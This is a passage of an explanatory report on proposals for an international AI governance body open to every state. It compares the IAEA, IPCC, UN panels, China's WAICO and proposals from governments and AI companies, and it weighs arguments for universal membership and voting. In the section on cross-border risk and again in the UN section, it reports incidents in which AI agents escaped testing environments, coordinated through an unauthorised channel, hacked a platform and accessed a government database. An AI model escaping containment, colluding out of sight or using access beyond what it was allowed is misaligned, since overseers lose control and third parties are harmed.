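# An AI governance body with a seat for every state: the proposals, and the IAEA, IPCC and UN models

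## What is an all-states body, and how can such bodies differ?

An all-states body for AI governance would be an intergovernmental organisation, open to every country, with some role in deciding how the world develops and uses artificial intelligence (AI). States create intergovernmental organisations, such as the World Health Organization, by agreement, and their members are governments. A number of governments, UN officials and scholars want an all-states body for AI. The models they cite most often are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research. A newer model is the UN process on AI, which consists of an expert panel and a yearly meeting, the Global Dialogue. It grew out of the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that UN members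 adopted in September 2024. China has also launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), and 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Critics in governments and companies expect an all-states body to be slow, short of expertise or a threat to national sovereignty.

The discussion draws heavily on older organisations for a practical reason. *Crafting International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by the legal scholar Maas (2024), cites research by Reinsberg and Westerwinter showing that states tend to model new organisations on existing ones with similar members and tasks. Copying lowers the uncertainty and cost of setting up.

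At the Shanghai conference that marked WAICO's creation, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "Every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). A seat can mean anything from permission to attend to a full vote. Here, an all-states body means an intergovernmental body that any state may join and that gives every member a seat in at least one decision-making organ. The definition requires only one such organ because many organisations give every member a place in a large assembly but leave much of the management to a smaller board.

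"Any state" usually means any of the 193 members of the UN. This excludes Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced AI chips. Some treaties also admit members that are not states. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the Global Green Growth Institute*, for example, lets regional organisations join, as well as any UN member that shares the institute's objectives.

A club, by contrast, is a group of states that chooses its own members. The usual example is the G7, made up of seven rich democracies. The IAEA also votes on applicants, but it judges them on whether they are able and willing to meet the obligations of membership, and it has around 180 member states.

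Other bodies seat companies, unions or experts. In the International Labour Organization, each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate, who vote individually. The UN Scientific Panel on AI works for all UN members, but no government sits on it. It consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity.

Writers on AI often don't distinguish clearly between kinds of international body. In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) use "international institution" for treaty organisations, small treaty secretariats, and informal groups such as the G7 and G20. A proposed "international AI institution" may therefore have no seat for most states.

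### Four separate choices

People debating a world AI body tend to conflate four choices: who may join, who votes, what the body does, and whether its decisions are binding. Deciding one leaves the others largely open.

A body open to every state need not give each state an equal vote. Nearly every state belongs to the International Monetary Fund, for instance, but it weights votes by each member's financial share. The United States holds about a sixth of the votes, enough to block any decision that requires 85 per cent of the vote.

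Giving every state a vote does not make a body's decisions binding. All 193 UN members vote in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on most subjects are recommendations. The Security Council has only 15 voting members, yet all 193 states are legally required to carry out its decisions.

Bodies with almost the same member states can have different tasks. For example, the World Meteorological Organization shares weather data, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets safety standards for air travel.

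Finally, many states may follow a rule even though it is not law. The Financial Action Task Force, a group of about 40 members, issues recommendations against money laundering. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues point out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) that many states outside the group adopt these recommendations because they see it as in their interest. The task force also publishes lists of countries whose controls it finds weak, which gives outsiders another reason to adopt them.

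### Consensus, majority and veto

The rule for passing a proposal matters as well as who votes. Under consensus, a proposal passes only if no member formally objects. Nobody has to vote in favour, so a government that dislikes a text can let it through by staying silent, but any member can block it.

Majority voting lets the larger side act over the objections of the smaller. In the UN General Assembly, each state has one vote, and a simple majority of those present and voting decides ordinary matters. The UN Charter, the UN's founding treaty, requires a two-thirds majority for matters it classes as important, including the budget and recommendations on peace and security. If all 193 members voted, a simple majority would be 97 votes and a two-thirds majority would be 129.

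A veto gives only named members the power to block a decision. In the UN Security Council, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States each have one.

Maas and Villalobos treat the choice between consensus and majority as an open question for any AI body, but some proposals do answer it. In one that they review, by Gutierrez, a forum of member states would decide by supermajority, meaning some fixed share above half.

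### How states can create one

The legal route determines how many governments have to agree at the start and how much the finished body can ask of them.

A new treaty organisation requires the most from governments, which must negotiate a founding agreement, sign it and then ratify it, in many countries by a vote in parliament. The negotiators choose how many ratifications the agreement needs to take effect. The IAEA's statute needed 18, including at least three from among Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and took effect in July 1957. A treaty binds only the states that join it, but those states can grant powers that no resolution could create, such as a right of inspection. WAICO is being set up by treaty. Cao and Sun (2026), in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*, reported in November 2026 that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the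 first to ratify.

A UN specialised agency is a treaty organisation that has an agreement with the UN. The UN's Economic and Social Council negotiates the agreement, and the General Assembly approves it. The agency keeps its own budget, members and governing organs. Under the constitution of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, every UN member has a right to join. Other states need a recommendation from the executive board and a two-thirds vote of the general conference. The constitution also bars the agency from intervening in matters that fall essentially within its members' domestic jurisdiction, so an agency can have broad membership without broad powers. The IAEA is not a specialised agency, although people often call it one. It has a separate agreement with the UN.

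The General Assembly can also create an organ by resolution. The resolution passes by a vote or without objection, and no country has to ratify it. Every UN member belongs from the first day. The UN children's fund, UNICEF, began this way in 1946, and in August 2025 the Assembly created the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue with a single resolution. The drawback is that such an organ has weak powers. The Assembly can only make recommendations to states about AI, so it cannot give an organ the right to enter a data centre against a government's will. A later Assembly can also rewrite the organ's mandate or close it.

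In a framework convention, states first agree a treaty of general duties and later add protocols, each a separate treaty that a state may ratify or decline. The Vienna Convention of 1985 committed its parties to little more than cooperation on protecting the ozone layer, and the Montreal Protocol added cuts in harmful chemicals two years later. The United States ratified the UN climate convention in 1992 but never ratified its Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for rich countries. Maas and Villalobos review Whitfield's proposal for a UN Framework Convention on AI, with a first protocol containing the enforceable rules. They list the success and adaptability of the framework model among the questions that still need research.

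One AI treaty is already called a framework convention, the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). Non-European states that helped draft it can sign, but others need an invitation, so it is closer to a club than to an all-states body.

Some bodies came about in other ways. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988 by their own decisions. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade began in the 1940s as a provisional arrangement and grew into the World Trade Organization over almost half a century. Erdélyi and Goldsmith have suggested a similar path for AI.

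The Security Council veto does not apply to treaties that states negotiate among themselves, votes in the General Assembly or decisions inside a specialised agency, so none of the five permanent members could use it to block an AI agency by any of these routes. Each could still decline to join, and an agency without the United States or China would cover little frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day).

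The veto does matter after a breach, when other states want sanctions or force, because only the Security Council can impose those on behalf of the whole UN. Nindler's proposal for an AI safety enforcement agency relies on that power in extreme cases. Any of the five permanent members could block its use, even to shield itself. Each can also block an amendment to the UN Charter, which takes effect only when all five have ratified it. Letting the General Assembly make binding rules on AI would require such an amendment.

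### What such a body might do

Much of the vocabulary for an AI body's tasks comes from two works published in 2023. One, by Ho and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, listed eight functions. Four concern science and technology: safety research, building agreement on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and widening access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as data and compute (the computing power used to train and run AI models). Ho and colleagues grouped these functions into four model institutions and acknowledged the weaknesses of each.

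*International Institutions for Advanced AI* describes a Commission on Frontier AI that would bring experts together to assess the evidence, much as the IPCC does. The commission would have far less to assess, because a recent IPCC report drew on 14,000 scientific papers, while research on the risks of advanced AI was thin when the paper was written. The paper also describes an Advanced AI Governance Organization that would set safety standards, help regulators adopt them and possibly check compliance, by means ranging from self-reporting to inspecting large data centres. It expresses doubt that standard-setting could keep pace with the technology.

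The Frontier AI Collaborative would buy or build AI systems and supply them to countries that commercial developers serve poorly. Because this might also spread dangerous capabilities, "International Institutions for Advanced AI" considers excluding states likely to use AI for non-peaceful ends. An all-states version could not exclude them. The last model, the AI Safety Project, would give leading researchers large amounts of compute and access to companies' models, but it might draw safety experts away from those companies. None of the four models has to be an all-states body, and two would include private companies or civil society groups.

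A few months later, Maas and Villalobos surveyed the wider field, sorting 49 proposals for new AI institutions into seven models, using 35 commonly cited precedents and 24 neglected ones. Their list overlaps heavily with the eight functions and adds emergency response, such as early warning of an AI accident. They found that most of the proposals were vague about the specific features an institution would need. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI*, a later guide to such initiatives, draws on their review for its own list of building blocks.

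Taken together, the two works yield seven main functions.

| Function | What the body does | Existing example | Closest model in Ho and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing science | Reports what the evidence supports | IPCC | Commission on Frontier AI |
| Building consensus | Gives governments a forum to agree on a response | Yearly UN climate conferences | None |
| Setting standards | Writes common rules or technical norms | ICAO | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
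| Verifying | Checks, by means other than trust, that commitments hold | IAEA | Advanced AI Governance Organization |
| Enforcing | Imposes a cost for breaches or restricts inputs | UN Security Council sanctions | Advanced AI Governance Organization, in part |
| Sharing benefits | Widens access to the technology | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Frontier AI Collaborative |
| Joint research | Pools money, staff and equipment | CERN, the European physics laboratory | AI Safety Project |

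Maas and Villalobos group verification and enforcement under one model, but the two are worth distinguishing. IAEA inspectors can establish that nuclear material is missing, but punishing the state responsible is largely up to other governments and the Security Council.

The next table compares four bodies on the four choices. The Global Dialogue fits the definition of an all-states body only loosely, since every UN member may take part but the meeting makes no binding decisions. WAICO's membership entry relies on a Chinese foreign ministry official's promise, made at the proposal stage, that any willing government could join, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*. The other WAICO entries come from *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作*, in which Sun and Zhou (2026) report that the founding agreement covers decision-making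 but do not give the voting rule.

| Body | Who may join | Who votes | What it does | Do its decisions bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Any state whose application the members approve | All members in the General Conference; 35 on the Board of Governors | Verifies, sets standards, shares benefits | Inspection agreements bind the states that conclude them; most safety standards are advisory |
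| IPCC | Any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization | All member governments, normally by consensus | Assesses science | No |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members, with companies, researchers and civil society also taking part | No votes; the co-chairs summarise the discussion | Builds consensus | No |
| WAICO | Any willing government | Member states, on a principle of sovereign equality; voting rule not reported | Shares benefits, builds consensus | Membership is to bring no "unnecessary" limits on national AI development |

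## Why do some governments and scholars want every state to have a seat?

*Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024) compares countries' membership of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. By its count, which advocates of an all-states body still quote, seven countries had joined all of them and 118 had joined none. The report came from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that Secretary-General António Guterres set up in October 2023 to advise on how the world should govern AI.

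The sample included the 2019 AI principles of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the G20, a 2022 declaration by ministers of the Global Partnership on AI, and a 2023 statement by G7 ministers. The other three were the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI convention and the declarations from the AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The advisory body wanted initiatives that spanned regions, so it left out purely regional texts. It also left out UN texts, such as UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. It counted governments that took part in their own right, but not those represented only through the European Union or the African Union.

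Twenty-one states had joined one initiative, 23 had joined two, and 24 had joined between three and six. The states that had joined none were mostly in the global South: 48 of the 54 states in the UN's African group, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific, and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean. One was in Eastern Europe, and none were in the UN's Western group.

The figure of seven depends heavily on which initiatives were sampled. Only G7 members could join the G7 statement, so no more than seven countries could have belonged to every initiative in the sample. Without that statement, nine countries would have belonged to all of them, and the 118 would still have belonged to none. The figure of 118 covers only initiatives outside the UN, a qualifier people often drop. *UN Opens Historic Debate on Global AI Governance*, a page from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, describes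 these countries as part of no major AI governance initiative. Yet every member of UNESCO adopted its recommendation, as Natorski (2025) notes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Adding that text to the sample would have cut the 118 to almost zero.

A country counted as absent was not necessarily excluded. The Bletchley Park summit was by invitation only, but the OECD lets non-members adhere to its principles, and Egypt and Peru have done so. The advisory body accepted that selectivity made sense early on, while governments were still experimenting, but it doubted that opening finished texts to other countries would bring in enough of them quickly enough.

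Nobody appears to have repeated the count for all 193 UN members. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) cites a narrower count from 2025, in which six of the 40 countries surveyed had signed all five main AI safety declarations and initiatives. Other figures suggest that participation has grown. According to Natorski, 54 states had joined the support group for the G7's voluntary AI principles by mid-2025, and more than 60 countries had endorsed the statement from that year's Paris summit. The 29 states that signed WAICO's founding agreement included 10 from Africa and 12 from Asia, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the first Global Dialogue, in July 2026, was also the first international AI forum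 to bring together all 193 UN members.

### What governments asked for in September 2026

In the General Assembly's yearly debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 statements mentioned AI, up from five in the debate four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, argued for universal participation, saying that AI will affect every state and so needs "rules that every State has had the opportunity to shape" (Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026).

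Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told a Security Council briefing on AI that week that decisions on managing the risks "cannot rest with a handful of companies or capitals" and belong in forums with universal participation under the UN (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). Dar was responding to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and had called on developers to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down until safety work and independent oversight could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the idea, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*. Dar took it seriously but warned that pacing "must not become a new form of gatekeeping", arguing that existing divides will get worse if a few set the pace while restrictions hold the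 rest back.

Three other governments cared more about access. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of DR Congo, said the digital divide "cannot become an intelligence divide". She backed the Global Dialogue and a proposed fund to build countries' AI capacity, and linked AI infrastructure to minerals such as cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have "a stake in shaping the rules" and also mentioned the continent's minerals. Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh, asked for technology transfer, training and affordable access.

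These are quite different requests. Barbados and Pakistan want every state involved. A few African seats might satisfy South Africa, and Bangladesh could get much of what it asked for without a seat. In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix quote, none of the five asked for an equal vote. They also don't speak for all developing countries, since Argentina, India and Nigeria put more weight on their own freedom to develop AI.

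### Five arguments

The case for a seat for every state rests on five arguments, which governments and scholars often run together.

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Those affected | People should have a say in decisions that seriously affect them. AI affects people in every state. | Every state should help to make the rules. |
| Cross-border risk | An AI accident or attack that starts in one state can harm others. No state can contain it alone. | Every state should take part in managing the risk. |
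| Relocation | Developers can move to states outside the rules. Fear of losing them leads other states to relax their own rules. | The rules should cover every state. |
| Compliance | States keep rules better when they helped to write them. Nobody can force most states to keep rules on AI. | Every state should help to write them. |
| Access | Rules on AI affect who gets chips, models and money. States that are absent cannot defend their interests. | Every state needs a seat, or the gap will widen. |

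The conclusions leave open whether a seat should bring a right to join, a right to be heard, a vote or a share of the benefits. A state can have one of these without the others. In the United Nations' *Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, the president said the Global Dialogue, which holds no votes, aims to ensure that every country "has a voice".

### Those affected should help make the rules

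Philosophers call the first premise of this argument the all-affected principle. The UN appealed to the same idea in a press release on the advisory body's work, warning that the effects of AI "risk being imposed on most people without their having any say" (quoted in IISD's *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Makes Proposals to Govern AI for Humanity*).

The principle gives good support to a right to be heard, but much less to equal votes for states, because it is about people. India has about 1.4 billion inhabitants and Tuvalu about 10,000, yet each has one vote in the General Assembly. The 97 least populous members, with less than 5 per cent of the world's population, could pass an ordinary resolution there. If a country's say should grow with the number of people affected, large countries should have more votes than small ones. Defenders of one vote per state usually appeal to a separate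 and possibly good reason, sovereign equality, which is the legal doctrine that all states have the same standing.

The argument also assumes that governments represent their people, and some do this badly. In The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), former heads of government and AI scholars warn that AI is enabling mass surveillance. A government that uses AI to watch its citizens does not represent their interest in privacy well.

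Giving seats to civil society, unions or companies might help, but governments tend to keep control. Natorski examined AI processes in the G7, the OECD, the UN and elsewhere, and found that states played the decisive role in setting the agenda, negotiating and carrying out the results, even where they consulted widely. During talks on the Global Digital Compact, the G77 (a bloc of developing countries) and China insisted that states lead the process. Taking away a bad government's seat does nothing for its people, who rarely have another way to take part in making international rules.

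### Risks that cross borders

The Center on International Cooperation describes two incidents in 2026 that made this argument more concrete. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. On the day of the disclosure, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned the Security Council about AI that operates outside human control, a danger that "none can contain alone", as The News International reported in *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

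The Australian case fits the premises well, since a US company's system got into a foreign government's data. But a country in Australia's position mainly needs prompt warning, a known contact and a chance to press for better precautions. A right to be heard, backed by a duty on others to share information, would provide these. A claim to a vote on how OpenAI tests its agents would go much further, and the argument would need more premises to support it.

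A common reply is that few states develop frontier AI, so those few should deal with the risk. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points out that advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability are mostly in the United States and China. Those two countries had reached a narrow deal on AI incidents by the September debate. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, adds that a small number of private companies make many of the most important decisions, including what to build, how fast and with what safeguards. Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN advisory body when it drafted its report, also stresses that states keep considerable power over markets, infrastructure and the companies themselves. But most of that power over frontier developers belongs to the states where they operate.

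The reply is strong for the newest models but weakens as they age. The advisory body noted that the most advanced systems keep getting more expensive while the cost of any given system falls. Dozens of countries may be able to obtain in a few years a capability that only two have today. The advisory body also argued that any absolute prohibitions on AI, comparable to the ban on human cloning, could be enforced only with worldwide support. Both points are reasons to bring more states in before they have the capability, but they again support membership more than a vote.

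### Developers that move

Chesterman expects companies to look for permissive jurisdictions when rules tighten. The advisory body feared a "race to the bottom", in which states compete for business by lowering their standards on safety and rights.

To prevent this, rules have to apply wherever a developer might go. This supports wide accession, meaning that any state can join and most have good reason to, but it does not support equal votes. A state that enforces the rules prevents developers from avoiding them there, even if it has less voting power than other states or none.

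Most states could not currently serve as a refuge for a company that trains frontier models, because such a company cannot easily move to a country without large data centres, reliable power and skilled staff. Almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States, according to figures cited in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026). Smaller systems are easier to move, so the argument about refuges applies to many more countries for those systems.

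An AI body might still offer votes as an inducement, because a government may refuse to join if it has no say. But states sometimes accept the rules of a body they don't belong to, as some do under pressure from the Financial Action Task Force's lists. An AI body that controlled something valuable, such as access to chips, could also put pressure on states outside it.

### States and the rules they helped to write

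Okolo and Raji want the "Global Majority", their term for marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania, to help create agreements instead of signing them after others have drafted them. One reason is that rules written elsewhere may not suit these countries. They cite critics who worry that poorer countries copying European rules will lack the capacity to enforce them. Governments also have more reason to carry out an agreement that reflects their own concerns, and those concerns differ. The African Union's AI strategy treats environmental damage and threats to African values as two of its four main categories of risk, while the European Union's AI Act sorts systems by how serious the risk is.

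That is plausible, but the evidence from AI agreements is mixed. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay all helped draft the Council of Europe's convention, but neither they nor any other Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025, ten months after it opened for signature. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Peru and Uruguay adhere to the OECD's principles without being members of the OECD. Neither case is strong evidence, because ten months is not long for a treaty and the OECD's principles are not binding. States can also take part in talks to resist a text. According to Natorski, Iran and Russia consistently tried to obstruct the talks on UNESCO's recommendation.

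If the premise is right, it supports giving every state a part in the drafting early enough to change the text. Whether it also supports giving every state a vote depends on how decisions are made. A state outvoted by a majority has little reason to think of the rule it opposed as its own. Consensus fits the argument better, because every state can hold out for changes.

A small foreign ministry can also make less use of a formal right to take part than a large one can. Natorski found that states' involvement in the UN's work on AI varied with their diplomatic capacity as well as their interests. A state with two or three diplomats to cover every subject at the UN may have nobody to send to an AI negotiation, even if it has a seat.

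### The gap in access

Okolo and Raji report that 37 per cent of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67 per cent worldwide, and that China and the United States together hold about 84 per cent of AI patents. Supporters of a seat for every state argue that leaving states out of rule-making makes these inequalities worse. There is some evidence for this. The advisory body found that the agendas of the existing clubs gave little space to subjects that matter to absent regions, such as access to compute, the governance of training data and help with building AI capacity.

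This argument mostly supports a share of the benefits, though, and a seat is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. A fund can pay for computing time in a country that has no vote on how the fund is run. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for building countries' capacity at the Global Dialogue in July 2026. The Tribune reported in *Bastian* (2026) that Sebastian Bastian, a minister in the Bahamas, warned that access will mean little to countries that cannot use and sustain the technology. He also wanted small island states included from the outset.

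Pakistan's worry about gatekeeping makes a better case for giving every state a vote. If an international body limited the training of powerful models, countries that already had such models would keep their lead, and countries without them would have to stop trying to catch up. The second group would want some control over how long the limit lasted and who was exempt. A right to speak at meetings would not give them that control, but equal votes for all 193 states would. So would a rule that any limit needs a majority of each group, which would protect the second group without letting it impose limits on the first.

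Some states can also bargain in other ways. DR Congo mines most of the world's cobalt and could negotiate directly with the countries and companies that need it. Bangladesh has less to offer the makers of AI, so it has more to gain from a common body that allocates access to AI according to rules.

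## Which international AI bodies have been proposed, and has any been founded?

UN officials, governments, companies and scholars have proposed at least a dozen international arrangements for AI since 2023. Only one, WAICO, has a signed founding agreement, and in November 2026 China was still setting it up. The other proposals range from a sentence in a speech to a detailed scheme with audits and chip controls. People who propose a new body usually explain what it should do but say much less about who would vote in it. Voting matters a great deal to countries like Pakistan, which fear that a few powers will control the pace of AI.

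### The UN: from an agency to a framework

In June 2023 reporters asked Secretary-General António Guterres about calls for an AI watchdog like the IAEA. He liked the idea because the IAEA combines technical knowledge with some regulatory powers, but said only member states could create such an agency. A month later, at the Security Council's first meeting on AI, he welcomed calls for a new UN entity and named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as possible models. An AI body like the IAEA would need inspectors, one like ICAO would need engineers to write safety standards, and one like the IPCC could operate with a small office that organises the work of outside scientists. Guterres therefore left open what powers the body would have, as well as its membership and voting rules.

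Guterres referred the question to the High-level Advisory Body on AI, the expert group that produced the figure of 118 absent countries. Its interim report, in December 2023, ranked seven possible functions roughly from easiest to hardest, starting with regular assessment of the technology and ending with compliance with binding norms. The final report, in September 2024, kept mostly to the easier functions. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* (2024) lists the report's seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network for building countries' capacity, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

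None of these was an agency with powers over states or companies. The advisory body wanted scientific assessment and regular political discussion first, but it accepted that member states might later need an institution able to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. Possible triggers included the prospect of systems that nobody could control or contain, and the use of systems that nobody could trace to a person, company or state. The advisory body also warned that a response might come too late if states waited for a threat to appear.

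By that standard, the case for an agency is stronger than it was in 2024, because a leading developer has since failed to contain its own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from their testing environments and hacked another company. The incident only partly fits the description, since people could still trace the agents to OpenAI. Governments also don't have to accept the triggers. The advisory body's members served as individuals, and its final report sets out what most of them agreed on.

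Guterres returned to the subject on 23 November 2026 at the Special Summit on AI Safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. He asked member states to develop "a globally inclusive and principles-based multilateral framework for AI risk management" within a year, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He wanted independent oversight to back it, and suggested that countries start by agreeing on shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for that oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he also wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries could learn from one another.

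A framework is less specific than the agency proposed in 2023. It could be a treaty, a political declaration or a list of principles, and states can adopt the last two without founding an organisation. "Globally inclusive" implies that every state would help write it. In the remarks the two outlets report, Guterres did not specify who would carry out the oversight, how states would adopt the framework or whether it would bind them.

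Guterres was due to leave office at the end of December, so someone else will be Secretary-General for most of the year. Member states had not yet chosen a successor. The Express Tribune reports that Guterres planned to advise the next Secretary-General that humanity needs proper control of AI to keep control of its world. A successor can argue for this, but governments would have to start the negotiations.

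The summit's text, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mainly asks governments, businesses, lenders and charitable foundations to spend more on helping the global South build AI capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that train and run most AI systems, to give every country a basic level of computing power. Mia Mottley, who hosted the summit as prime minister of Barbados, reported support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Xinhua mentions calls for stronger institutions to manage AI risks, but no new organisation, vote or binding commitment. Sharing chips wouldn't require a new organisation, since a group of Caribbean governments could set up a pool with a single willing funder.

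### What governments have asked for

Two months before the Barbados summit, a group of governments had made a more specific request in *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its list of 22 names begins with Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, who published it on 21 September. Its third request was that UN member states "explore creating an international institution". The institution would set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger agreed extra duties or consultations.

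The last of these functions goes beyond what most existing bodies do. States would agree in advance on a threshold of worrying ability, such as a model being able to improve its own successors without human help. If tests showed that a new model had reached the threshold, the institution would call governments together, perhaps before the developer released the model. Governments would then not have to agree during a crisis on whether the situation called for a meeting. But the Call leaves open who would set the thresholds, who would run the tests, which states would attend and what they could decide.

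The Call's wording on verification is also cautious. An institution that can "enable" verification might send out inspectors or only write methods for national regulators to use. The first request, for companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release, has a similar gap. A company cannot make a test mandatory for its competitors, so governments would have to, and the Call does not commit its signatories to passing such laws.

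The request is addressed to all UN members, so every state could help create the institution, but this doesn't guarantee each of them a seat in it. The founders could still choose a small board, weighted votes or membership limited to states that meet certain conditions. The signatories promised only to welcome recent initiatives and to ask for more.

The 22 signatories came from 20 countries and the European Commission, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. Eleven of the countries are European. Kenya, South Africa, Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Singapore, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed, but no country in Latin America or the Caribbean did. The statement stayed open to other leaders. A day later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and noted that the United States and China, where most frontier AI is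 developed, were missing, as were the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India.

Stanciuc reports that Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the United Kingdom's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. Other states might later be able to join, but most of them would have no part in drafting the agreement.

Türkiye, whose foreign minister signed the Call, has also called for a UN convention on AI. A convention would bind the states that ratify it, but it would not have to create an organisation. Many conventions have only a small secretariat and a regular meeting of their parties. Negotiators of an AI convention would have to decide whether its parties could adopt new rules by majority vote.

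### What AI companies have proposed

OpenAI has suggested an international body in several forms. The first proposal, *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), was written by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of the company. It said the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the systems of that time. The authority would cover any project above a certain level of capability or of resources such as compute. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment.

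The three proposed reaching this in stages, with companies first adopting some of the future agency's requirements voluntarily and individual countries then putting them into law. The three wanted the agency to focus on risks to humanity's existence and leave other matters, such as what an AI system may say, to each country. They did not settle which states would join the agency or how its members would vote.

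In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the company would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Speaking hours before Donald Trump met Xi Jinping, Lehane argued that the United States could use its lead in AI to create such a body. In June, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind discussed common standards for advanced models with heads of government at the G7 summit in France. People at those talks attributed the idea of an international forum to Altman.

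Altman described the forum in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. It would bring together government representatives, independent technical experts and others, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). It would set standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and act as a check on AI companies, which might otherwise race unsafely because of commercial rivalry. It would also make the technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed the rules. Altman cited aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models.

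The offer of access resembles the bargain behind the IAEA, in which states accept checks and receive help with a valuable technology. It gives countries without frontier AI a reason to join. But the US government largely controls the supply. A few weeks before Altman's article, the Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic briefly had to withdraw both. If the US could still cut off a government that joined Altman's forum and followed its rules, the promise of access would be worth much less.

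A US-led body could still seat nearly every state, as the International Monetary Fund does. "US-led" could mean extra votes, a permanent seat on a board, an American director or a meeting that Washington convenes. Altman's description, as SiliconANGLE reports it, fits any of these. It also leaves open who would decide whether an applicant had followed the rules, which might matter more to a small country than how votes are formally distributed.

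The forum's binding force is also unclear. Analysts at Brookings, a US research institute, argued that the G7 should accept the industry's help with standards only if governments make the resulting agreement enforceable. Otherwise, companies could ignore the rules they had helped write.

By September OpenAI had moved away from describing an organisation. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for "compatible international approaches" to measuring capabilities, managing risk and keeping AI under human control, but named no body to oversee them. Lehane wanted the United States to set credible standards at home first. The post was tougher than Altman's forum in another respect, because Lehane asked governments to agree on when and how AI development should slow or stop. Lehane also supported binding safety requirements in US law for the few laboratories that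 build the most capable systems. Compatible national laws would be easier to achieve than a new organisation, but they would give other countries no say over American rules except through ordinary diplomacy.

Anthropic has also backed an international watchdog, according to SiliconANGLE, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put more weight on firm regulation. He has argued for rules closer to those of the US Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and can ground them. That agency belongs to one government, and other countries rely heavily on its certificates but have no vote on how it issues them. A handful of companies and governments could also act on Amodei's call to "pace the frontier" without giving every state a seat.

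### Inspections, chips and a power to pause

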